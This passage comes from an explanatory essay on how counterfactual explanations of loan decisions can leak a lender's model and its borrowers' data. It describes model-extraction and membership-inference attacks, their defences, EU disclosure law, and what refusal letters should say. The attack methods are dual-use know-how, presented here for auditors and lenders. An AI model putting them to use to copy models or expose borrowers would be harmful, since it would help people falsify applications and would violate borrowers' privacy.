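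Another reason is that the boundaries of common neural networks consist of flat pieces, and a flat piece takes only one explanation. For these networks, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the feature space into cells small enough for the boundary to be flat within each. If the boundary crosses k cells, and each contains the closest counterfactual for at least a share v of all possible queries, the chance of a complete reconstruction is at least

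1 − k(1 − v)^n.

With k = 10 and v = 0.05, 100 queries succeed with a probability of at least 94%. The chance of failure falls exponentially with n, but a complicated boundary needs more queries because it has a larger k and a smaller v. Both k and v are hard to calculate for a real model, so an auditor can't use the formula to set a safe number of explanations.

### Exact copies of tree ensembles

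Decision trees have stepped boundaries, so tangents don't help. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to recover the thresholds instead. The attacker submits the record at the centre of a region and requests the closest record in that region with the other decision. Each feature that differs between the two records must have a threshold at its new value. The attacker splits the region at those thresholds and repeats the process in each part, stopping when a part contains no counterfactual.

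For example, the lender with three small trees approves anyone with either an income of at least 2 and accounts of at least 1.5, or an income of at least 1.5 and accounts of at least 3. Suppose both features run from 0 to 5.

1. The centre, (2.5, 2.5), is approved. The closest refusal is just below an income of 2, so the attacker divides the space there.
2. In the upper part, the centre is (3.5, 2.5), also approved. The closest refusal is just below accounts of 1.5, which gives another division.
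3. In the lower part, the centre is (1, 2.5), a refusal. The closest approval is (1.5, 3), which reveals thresholds for both features and divides this part into four.
4. One query in each of the six remaining parts finds no counterfactual, so every record within a part gets the same decision.

Nine queries have produced a perfect copy. It doesn't show that the lender uses three trees, but it makes the same decision about everyone.

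In the experiments, this method reached perfect fidelity on decision trees with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact attack. It also worked on random forests, though Khouna and colleagues tested those only on a five-feature version of COMPAS. In the worst case, however, the attack could need on the order of 10 billion queries for 10 features with 10 thresholds each.

The attacker also needs an unusual service that always finds the closest counterfactual, explains approvals, and lets the user restrict the search to a chosen region. A letter with one fixed suggestion offers none of this, but an online tool with adjustable limits on each feature might come close, so an auditor should test the tool that customers use.

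Less exact explanations are not necessarily safer. When Khouna and colleagues trained copies of models using the methods of Aïvodji and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, copies trained on approximate counterfactuals from DiCE had higher fidelity than those trained on exact ones. They suggest that the approximate counterfactuals were more varied and so covered more of the input space.

### Which explanations leak less

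Dissanayake and Dutta compared six kinds of explanation on HELOC, using their own attack and 200 queries.

| Explanation | Fidelity, test records | Fidelity, even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Closest record, ℓ2 | 96% | 95% |
| Closest record, ℓ1 | 96% | 95% |
| DiCE with four features fixed | 95% | 94% |
| Nearest real record from the approved side | 96% | 95% |
| ROAR | 95% | 92% |
| C-CHVAE | 82% | 78% |

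Only C-CHVAE, which searches among records that a generative model produces, leads to copies with noticeably lower fidelity. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on the Adult dataset, where copies had a fidelity of 77% to 83% with C-CHVAE and 89% to 97% with the other types of explanation.

This is weak evidence that C-CHVAE protects a model. The attack on HELOC assumes that counterfactuals lie near the boundary, but those from C-CHVAE often lie well inside the approved region. On evenly spread records, doubling the queries from 100 to 200 lowered the attack's fidelity from 89% to 78%, which suggests that the assumption was making the copy less accurate. Ordinary training on the same 100 queries gave 90%. An attacker who knew that the lender used C-CHVAE could choose a more suitable method. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low fidelity to generative models' generally weak performance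 on tables. If they are right, applicants may also be getting poor advice.

Other forms of explanation can also reveal the model. A single explanation that reports how strongly the score responds to each feature reveals the weights of a linear model, which are (2, 1) for the loan rule. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction. Their own earlier attack used lists of important features to choose which records to submit next, and used 100 queries to closely copy a logistic regression on breast cancer data. *Cutpurse* (2026) also studies extraction from tabular models without assuming that the attacker receives counterfactuals.

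### Smoother models are easier to copy

Dissanayake and Dutta trained several versions of a network with different penalties on large weights. A stronger penalty makes a network smoother, meaning its output changes less for a given change in the input. The smoother versions were easier to copy, as their theory suggests. If the original network and its copy agree at the counterfactuals, and neither changes quickly, they can't differ much between those points.

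Adversarial training also tends to make a model smoother, so it may make extraction easier. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it varied only the penalty on weights, and adversarial training has other effects. It may make some searches for recourse fail, which would give the attacker fewer explanations. It may also make the model refuse nearly everyone, in which case a copy that refuses everyone would have high fidelity. A lender can test whether adversarial training makes its model easier to extract by running the same attack before and after the training.

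Smoothness makes no difference to the one-explanation attack on a linear model. The rule that discourages false accounts is 2·income + 0.2·accounts − 4.2. Under this rule, the ℓ2-closest advice for (1, 1) is a change of about (0.99, 0.099). Anyone planning to lie can see from the 10-to-1 ratio that income is the feature to lie about.

### What explanations reveal about past borrowers

Explanations can also disclose information about the people in the training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was used to train the model. If the model belongs to a lender, learning that the record was used could reveal that the person once borrowed from that lender.

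In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel tested whether counterfactuals reveal which records a model was trained on. Their attacks use the distance between a record and its counterfactual, since models often behave differently on their training records than on new ones. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the results varied widely. On the HELOC data set, with counterfactuals generated by C-CHVAE, the attack identified 5.13% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. In several tests on Adult and a diabetes data set, it did little better than guessing.

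How often the attack on HELOC is right when it flags someone as a member depends on the share of members among the people tested. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would flag about 51 members and 10 others, so most of its flags would be right. Among 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, it would flag the same 51 members and 990 others, so about 95% would be wrong. This leak came from C-CHVAE, the type of explanation that revealed least about the model in Dissanayake and Dutta's test on HELOC. The studies used different models, but a lender can't assume that an explanation that reveals little about the model also protects the borrowers.

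*Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that counterfactuals make membership inference much more effective. Oksuz and colleagues give the figures for one of its data sets, recordings of brain activity, where the attack's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. The effect may be different for loan records.

The most direct leak occurs when the lender uses a real customer as the counterfactual. Goethals and colleagues described this danger in 2023 and called it explanation linkage. Suppose the lender answers the applicant at (1, 1) with the full record of an approved customer at (2, 1), including age, postcode and occupation. A neighbour who recognises the customer from those details also learns their income. Otto and colleagues recount that an anonymisation method can reduce the risk but makes the explanation somewhat worse. In the HELOC comparison, showing real customers revealed at least as much of the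 model as showing the closest artificial records, so it added a privacy risk without protecting the model.

An explanation can also reveal its recipient's personal data. A letter that prints the whole changed record repeats every value that did not change, so anyone who intercepts it learns most of the applicant's details. Listing only the changes avoids this. Oksuz and colleagues stress that limits on queries do not prevent such leaks, because someone who reads the letter does not need to submit a query.

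### Defences

Limiting the number of queries works best when each query takes effort. One person can easily run 400 checks on a free online calculator but would struggle to submit 400 formal loan applications. Aïvodji and colleagues warn that monitoring for suspicious patterns is unlikely to catch an attack that sends only a few queries in one batch, and that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. If one explanation is enough to reveal a linear rule, a limit can't protect it, because any usable limit allows at least one query.

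**Explaining only refusals** rules out the attack by Wang and colleagues but not the one by Dissanayake and Dutta. On HELOC with 200 initial queries, the second attack reached 92% fidelity on test records with explanations of refusals only, and 98% when the attacker also had explanations of approvals and counterfactuals of counterfactuals. On the credit card data, the figures were 98% and 99%. For the loan rule, the attacker needs to find only one refusal. If income and accounts both run from 0 to 5, the lender refuses a quarter of all possible records, so 10 random queries have a 94% chance of including at least one refusal.

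**Noise and rounding.** Suppose the lender rounds each suggested value up to a whole number, so that (1.8, 1.4) becomes (2, 2). The suggested change is now (1, 1), and the applicant would wrongly infer that the weights are equal. But an honest applicant must now make a change of length 1.41 instead of 0.89, and an attacker can correct the error with further queries, even ones that return only decisions. For example, the lender approves (2, 1), which the wrong rule would refuse.

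Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one person's record, usually by adding noise during training. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) apply it when training the network that generates the counterfactuals. They report that this made model extraction less successful but the explanations worse. Oksuz and colleagues describe the copied models' fidelity as falling towards the level reached without counterfactuals.

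This defence is limited because differential privacy protects the training records, not the decision boundary. Even if the lender had learned the weights 2 and 1 with perfect privacy for its borrowers, (1.8, 1.4) would still reveal both weights. Extraction probably became harder because the counterfactuals were less informative, which would also explain why they were worse. Ezzeddine and colleagues added the noise only to the generator, so the model that makes the decisions could still leak information about its training data.

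The owner of a model can watermark it by training it to give distinctive answers to certain queries, so that a copy gives them too. This helps to prove theft if a competitor offers the copy to the public. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that a watermark is useless against someone who keeps the copy private, as an applicant would when using it to find lies that would help their application.

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence works uniformly well, and a lender may be legally required to keep explaining its decisions. For a simple model, it is safer to assume that applicants will learn the rule and to choose a rule that does little harm once they know it. For example, someone who learns that a verified rise in income leads to approval can act on this only by earning more or forging payslips.

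### Testing a lender's own system

To measure what explanations add, an auditor should run the same attack with and without them. Oksuz and colleagues recommend keeping everything else fixed, including the number of queries, the attacker's data and the type of copy. They found that many studies change several of these at once, which makes it impossible to tell how much the explanations contributed. They also recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries, because the main benefit to the attacker is often needing fewer queries.

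Average fidelity can hide errors near the decision boundary, where a copy is most useful. Suppose a copy agrees with the lender on 95% of cases and all its mistakes are among the 10% of applicants closest to the boundary. It is then wrong on half of those applicants, and an attacker planning a small lie would gain little from it. An auditor should therefore report fidelity near the boundary separately.

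For membership inference, Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting how many members the attack identifies when it wrongly flags at most 1% of non-members. An attack's average accuracy can be unremarkable even when it seriously threatens a few people, because it may identify them reliably but do no better than chance on everyone else.

### Copies made for honest purposes

Outside auditors can use the same methods when a lender won't hand over its model. Dissanayake and Dutta cite a 2023 study by Yadav and colleagues on auditing linear classifiers and decision trees with counterfactual explanations. To test whether sex affects decisions, an auditor can submit two refused records that differ only in sex and compare the incomes the lender recommends. This works even if the lender never suggests changing sex. In the loan example with accounts held fixed, the required income is 2 for someone with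 one account and 1.5 for someone with two, so each extra account lowers the required income by half a unit.

For a more complicated model, the auditor can train a copy and test it on thousands of cases. The copy may be wrong about the group the auditor is concerned about, so the auditor should confirm any finding by submitting some of those cases to the lender.

Applicants could also use a copy to estimate their chances privately. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest building one from explanations pooled by many people. This would help because applying for a credit card can lower a person's credit score, so it is better to avoid hopeless applications. The copy would be least reliable for people close to approval, who have the most reason to consult it. For example, a copy with the shifted boundary at 2·income + accounts = 4 would approve the applicant at (1.5, 1.2), whom the lender would refuse.

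## Deciding what to tell refused applicants

Applicants may be able to work out a simple rule from one or two letters, so a lender has to consider this when deciding what to include in them. The law sets a minimum, but how much more to disclose depends mostly on which features the lender checks and which of them affect repayment.

### The legal minimum in the European Union

Two European Union laws are relevant to refusal letters, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Lenders elsewhere have to start from their own country's rules.

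Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

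In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase means for credit scores. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score Dun & Bradstreet sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

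The Court of Justice set a different standard. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this standard, and a company must still give an explanation when its model is complicated. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

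That is very close to a counterfactual explanation, since "With an income of 2 you would have been approved" gives a variation and its result. But the Court only said that a national court *could* accept such an explanation. If the lender tells the applicant at (1, 1) only the income target, the applicant doesn't learn that accounts counted too. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than the judgment by saying that people must also be able to understand how the company used their data.

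The duty to explain also has a different purpose from recourse. The Court ties it to the right to contest the decision, so an explanation may have to mention features that sensible advice would leave out. The Vienna court's expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data behind the customer's score. She could have objected to the use of her date of birth, even though she could not have changed it to get a phone contract.

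Another part of Article 15 gives people access to the data itself, which lets them find mistakes. Suppose an applicant has three accounts but the lender recorded one. With the correct record, (1, 3), the applicant scores 0 and should have been approved. A perfect explanation of the rule would not reveal the error unless the applicant also saw the recorded value.

Lenders cannot avoid these obligations by calling the model a trade secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure would apply to a lender whose explanations consist of real customers' records. The Court held that a country may not deny access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian law did.

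Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). Credit scoring is among the high-risk uses, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's preamble refers to decisions based *mainly* on the output (DATUREX, *Recital 171*), so the right can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it (Article 86, as published by DATUREX).

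The dates are less clear. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. For credit scoring, the requirements that include Article 15, on resisting adversarial examples, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. Article 86 therefore still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, which suggests that the right it grants already exists.

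A lender could argue otherwise because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. It could also point out that the amending regulation exempts systems already in service before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even if the lender is right, the GDPR already requires it to explain fully automated decisions. Where a loan officer is involved, the cautious course is to explain anyway.

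Once both duties apply, a lender will have to resist attacks and explain its refusals. These duties don't conflict, because explaining a refusal doesn't require the lender to make approval easy. If training against attacks raises the income an applicant needs from 2 to 2.5, the lender can explain the refusal by giving 2.5 as the required income, though the applicant may well be unhappy with that answer.

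### Five forms of explanation

A lender can tell a refused applicant a little or a lot about the decision. The table shows five options for what to tell the applicant at (1, 1) under the original loan rule.

| Form | Example | What an honest applicant gains | What a dishonest applicant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | "Your income and number of accounts were too low." | Knows which entries to check for mistakes | Knows which entries to falsify |
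| Direction of change | "A higher income or more accounts would have helped." | Knows which way to move, but not how far | Can exaggerate until approved |
| One target | "With an income of 2 you would have been approved." | Has a goal to plan for | Knows the smallest income to claim |
| Several alternatives | "You needed an income of 2, or 3 accounts." | Can choose the easier route | Can choose the route nobody checks |
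| Full rule | "Twice your income plus your accounts must be at least 5." | Can test any plan and check the lender's arithmetic | Can find the smallest lie for any record |

Principal reasons are less neutral than they seem, because their order depends on a choice that the applicant never sees. A lender can rank reasons by comparing the applicant with a typical approved customer and seeing which feature accounts for more of the gap in score. Against a customer at (2, 2), the applicant loses 2 points on income and 1 on accounts, so income comes first. Against a customer at (1.5, 3), who has the same score of 1, the applicant loses 1 point on income and 2 on accounts, so accounts come first. A lender that prints only the top reason could therefore lead the same applicant to try to earn more or to open accounts, depending on which customer it used for comparison.

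Telling people the direction without the amount, as a compromise between openness and secrecy, mostly hurts honest applicants, who need the exact figure to decide whether the effort is worthwhile. Someone who works hard to raise their income to 1.5 still scores 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, and the lender refuses them again. Someone who is lying can write 3 as easily as 2, so the exact figure helps them only if larger claims attract more suspicion.

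Offering alternatives is kinder to an applicant who can't earn more, but in this example the only alternative is to add accounts. The lender doesn't check these, and adding them doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. Giving applicants both targets also reveals the lender's whole rule. Alternatives are more useful when each one is a real improvement that the lender can verify.

The full rule is the most useful form for someone whose circumstances are changing. An applicant who plans to close their only account can see that they will need an income of 2.5 instead of 2. This rule is short enough to state completely and clearly in one sentence, but the full rule for an ensemble of several hundred trees would be the kind of disclosure that the Court found inadequate.

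Which feature the lender discloses matters more than whether it gives a precise target or only names a reason. A precise income target is little help to a dishonest applicant if the lender checks payslips, but one who learns only that accounts were a reason can immediately invent some. Since the lender may have to reveal that it used accounts, it shouldn't rely on keeping this secret. It can instead give accounts less weight, as in the constructed rule 2·income + 0.2·accounts − 4.2, where invented accounts add little to the score.

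### Why a lender might withhold advice

Research on recourse usually assumes that lenders will provide it. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) ask whether a lender that cares only about its own returns would do so. In their model, the lender gains 1 from each repaid loan, loses 1 on each default and gets nothing from a refusal. It decides which refused applicants to advise.

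The applicants share information, as people do on online forums. Each record that the lender approves or recommends becomes public with a fixed probability. A refused applicant can follow the lender's advice, if there is any, or falsely claim to match a public record. They choose whichever costs less, and do nothing if both cost more than approval is worth. Only following the advice changes their chance of repaying, but the lender cannot tell which option they chose.

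The causal loan example used earlier shows why such a lender might keep quiet. An applicant from (1, 1) who really raises their income to 2 repays 73% of the time, and one who only claims to repays 27% of the time. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the expected return is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 on the honest applicant and −0.46 on the liar, so the loss on one liar cancels the gain on one honest applicant. If a default costs twice as much, the returns are 0.19 and −1.19, and the loss on one liar cancels the gain on about six honest applicants.

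Suppose that advice to reach an income of 2 is posted on a forum and leads 60 people to earn more and 40 to lie. With the higher cost of default, the lender gains 60 × 0.19 = 11.4 from the first group and loses 40 × 1.19 = 47.6 on the second, so it would do better to advise nobody. But if payslip checks catch nine out of ten liars, the loss falls to about 5 and the advice becomes profitable.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations on the Adult dataset, on law students' bar exam results and on a table they call German Credit, although the paper they cite for it is about credit card customers. In each of 100 runs, they randomly set how burdensome honest change and lying were, and they set the chance of publication at 70%. As the lender advised more people, the share who lied generally rose and the share who made honest changes fell. Other publication rates gave similar results.

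This is good evidence that lenders can have an incentive to withhold advice, but weak evidence of how strong that incentive is in practice. The lender in the model cannot check anything, and how hard it is to lie compared with improving is an assumption. The paper also argues that withholding advice pushes people towards lying, because they aren't told how to improve honestly. That may be true of the person who receives no advice, but in the simulations withholding advice reduced lying overall, because each new piece of advice gave everyone else another record to copy.

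When lenders withhold advice, applicants have to make larger changes to be approved, and Chen and colleagues find that this burden can fall unequally by race, sex and age. They propose subsidies that lower the cost of honest changes. If improving costs an applicant 0.8 and lying costs 0.5, the applicant lies, but if a subsidy halves the cost of improving to 0.4, the applicant improves. Unlike fines for lying, subsidies require no verification and cannot punish truthful people by mistake. In the simulations, strong subsidies reduced the gaps between groups, but weaker ones sometimes widened the gap in who made honest changes, because they helped only people who could already almost afford to change. Someone also has to pay for the subsidies, and the study does not establish whether the benefits justify the expense.

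### Combining recourse with detection

The case for withholding advice changes when lenders can detect false claims. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and applicants who keep adapting to each other. Lenders are either moderate or strict. Good applicants would repay anyway, and can apply as they are or work to raise their score further. Bad applicants would default unless they improve, and can either improve or fake improvement. Within each group, a strategy becomes more common when it does better than average.

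In the main runs, half the applicants are good. An applicant gains 50 from approval and loses 5 by improving honestly or 1 by faking. A lender gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default. The table shows where the model ends up if every strategy starts out equally common.

| Assumption | Lenders | Good applicants | Bad applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lenders miss all fakes | All strict | All make extra effort | All fake and are refused |
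| Moderate lenders catch all fakes | All moderate | All apply as they are | All improve |
| Moderate lenders miss all fakes, but strict ones offer recourse | About 65% strict | All make extra effort | All improve |

In the first case, lenders make no wrong decisions by the end, but this accuracy requires good applicants to prove themselves to strict lenders. When moderate lenders reliably detect fakes, the problem disappears from 96% of the starting points that Couto and colleagues tried. Recourse gets bad applicants to improve without requiring every lender to detect fakes, but good applicants still have to make the extra effort.

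From some other starting points, the third case never settles. When nearly all lenders are moderate, bad applicants start faking because it is easier than improving. Lenders lose money and become stricter, so bad applicants go back to improving. Strict lenders then lose business from good applicants who won't make the extra effort, and lenders relax again.

The centre of this cycle can be calculated by hand. Faking saves an applicant 5 − 1 = 4 but loses them a benefit of 50 if the lender is strict. The saving and the expected loss balance when 4/50 = 8% of lenders are strict. A moderate lender gains 10 from each good applicant, whom a strict lender would refuse, but loses 50 on each fake. With equal numbers of good and bad applicants, the gains and losses balance when 10/50 = 20% of the bad applicants fake.

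By the same arithmetic, a single lender could make faking no more attractive than improving if it checked a random 8% of applications and refused anyone it caught lying. If honest improvement cost 30 instead of 5, the lender would have to check (30 − 1)/50 = 58% of applications.

Strict lenders in this model catch every fake in all three cases, so the model doesn't show what recourse would do without detection. With recourse, strict lenders also approve bad applicants who improve, because those applicants know what to change. Offering advice and checking the results therefore work together. This agrees with the payslip calculation for the invented lender, and with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a bank might limit its advice to people whose features are easier to verify.

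Reacting faster doesn't necessarily protect lenders. In one set of runs without recourse, 85% of applicants were good and a repaid loan earned 20. The share of starting points that led to a state where moderate lenders approved every fake rose from 30% when lenders adapted as fast as applicants to 52% when they adapted five times as fast. Couto and colleagues acknowledge that a 2021 study by Zrnic and colleagues reached a different conclusion about speed, so this finding is far from settled.

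Both studies use simulated applicants who compare costs exactly. Real people misread letters, and some won't lie even when lying is easy and profitable. A lender can't learn from either model how many of its own applicants would misread a letter or refuse to lie.

### Openness or secrecy

The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that people cannot challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions if they cannot see why they were made. The Austrian phone customer is a good example, since the information she received didn't match the decision. If a lender gives its reasons but not the exact threshold, applicants can still object to the use of sex or age, but they can't detect mistakes in calculation. An applicant at (2, 1) whom the lender wrongly refuses has no way to know that 2 should have been enough.

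Publishing the loan rule is also fairer to people without advisers. A broker who has seen letters to two clients may know the whole rule and can sell that knowledge. Keeping the rule secret then hides it only from people who have no broker and don't read the right forum. A lender could answer that a few well-advised liars do less damage than thousands would. That is a serious objection for features the lender can't check, but when it checks income against payslips, publishing the rule mainly helps the people it would like to lend to.

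The best argument for secrecy is that a feature such as the number of accounts stops being a useful sign of repayment once enough people add accounts just to raise their score. Verifying the accounts doesn't solve this, because they may be real, as they are when someone is added to a stranger's credit card. Giving the feature less weight does solve it, but hurts some reliable applicants. A lender may reasonably decide to tell applicants that the number of accounts affected the decision without volunteering how much. It should expect the amount to become known anyway, and be ready to reduce the weight when that happens.

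Secrecy about the checks is easier to defend. The lender can tell applicants that it verifies income, and even that it checks some applications at random, without saying which ones. Random checks deter lying only if nobody can predict them, and an honest applicant loses nothing by not knowing whether the lender will examine their payslip.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker argument for withholding information than it seems. The EU's definition of a trade secret requires that the information not be readily accessible to people in the field. If anyone can work out a lender's rule from its letters by solving two equations, the lender may find it hard to argue that the rule meets this requirement. Couto and colleagues also point to earlier research suggesting that complete opacity can hurt the institution as well as its applicants.

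### An order of decisions

1. **Establish the legal minimum.** List every feature the model uses, including those that no advice would mention, and make sure an ordinary reader of the letter could tell which of their data counted. Give applicants a secure way to see the recorded values and correct them. If part of the explanation seems to involve a trade secret, prepare the material for the authority or court instead of leaving it out and hoping that nobody asks.

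2. **Decide which features to verify.** Start with those that affect repayment and that people can easily misstate. Suppose one in ten returning applicants would lie about income, and a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns. Checking everyone's income then saves about 0.1 × 1.19 = 12% of the profit on a repaid loan per application, and is worthwhile if each check costs less than that. For features that do not affect repayment, reduce the weight first, since checking only stops the changes that are false.

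3. **Choose the form of explanation.** A good default is to name all the features used and give one target for a feature that is verified and affects repayment. Add alternatives only if they meet the same two conditions. Keep the explanation of the past decision separate from the advice about the next one, because only the advice needs a safety margin. For the applicant at (1, 1), the lender could write:

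> We refused your application because your income and number of accounts were too low together. We recorded 1 for each. We would have approved it with an income of 2 and the same number of accounts. If you apply again, an income of 2.25 would be safer, because our rules may change slightly. We check income against payslips. You can correct your details, tell us why you disagree, or ask a member of staff to review the decision.

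This letter is accurate under both the original loan rule and the version with less weight on accounts. The target of 2.25 would also be enough after the worst model update considered earlier, under which the applicant would need 2.21. If the search finds no target that meets the conditions, the lender should say so and still explain the refusal.

4. **Monitor what people do with it.** Count how many returning applicants report values just above the target, and compare their repayment with what the lender expected. If people from (1, 1) who report an income of 2 repay 55% of the time instead of 73%, and false claimants repay 27% of the time, about two in five probably never raised their income. Other explanations are possible, such as a recession, so the lender should examine a sample of payslips before blaming the letter.

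An auditor should also look for people who received no advice. Rerunning the search for these applicants will show whether the lender withheld a suitable target. Comparing the results by sex, age and other protected characteristics will show which groups most often go without advice.

A lender that is unsure how much to disclose can test two lawful letters on randomly chosen applicants, one giving a direction for change and the other a target. If it expects false claims to rise from 5% to 10% of renewed applications, it needs about 435 returning applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It should also record how many people in each group reapply and how many have really improved, because a letter that discourages people from reapplying would also reduce the number of false claims.

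Before each model update, the lender should run the targets from its recent letters through the new model. If an applicant did what the letter advised and the lender has verified it, it is fairest to approve them under the old rule, even if they don't meet the new one.
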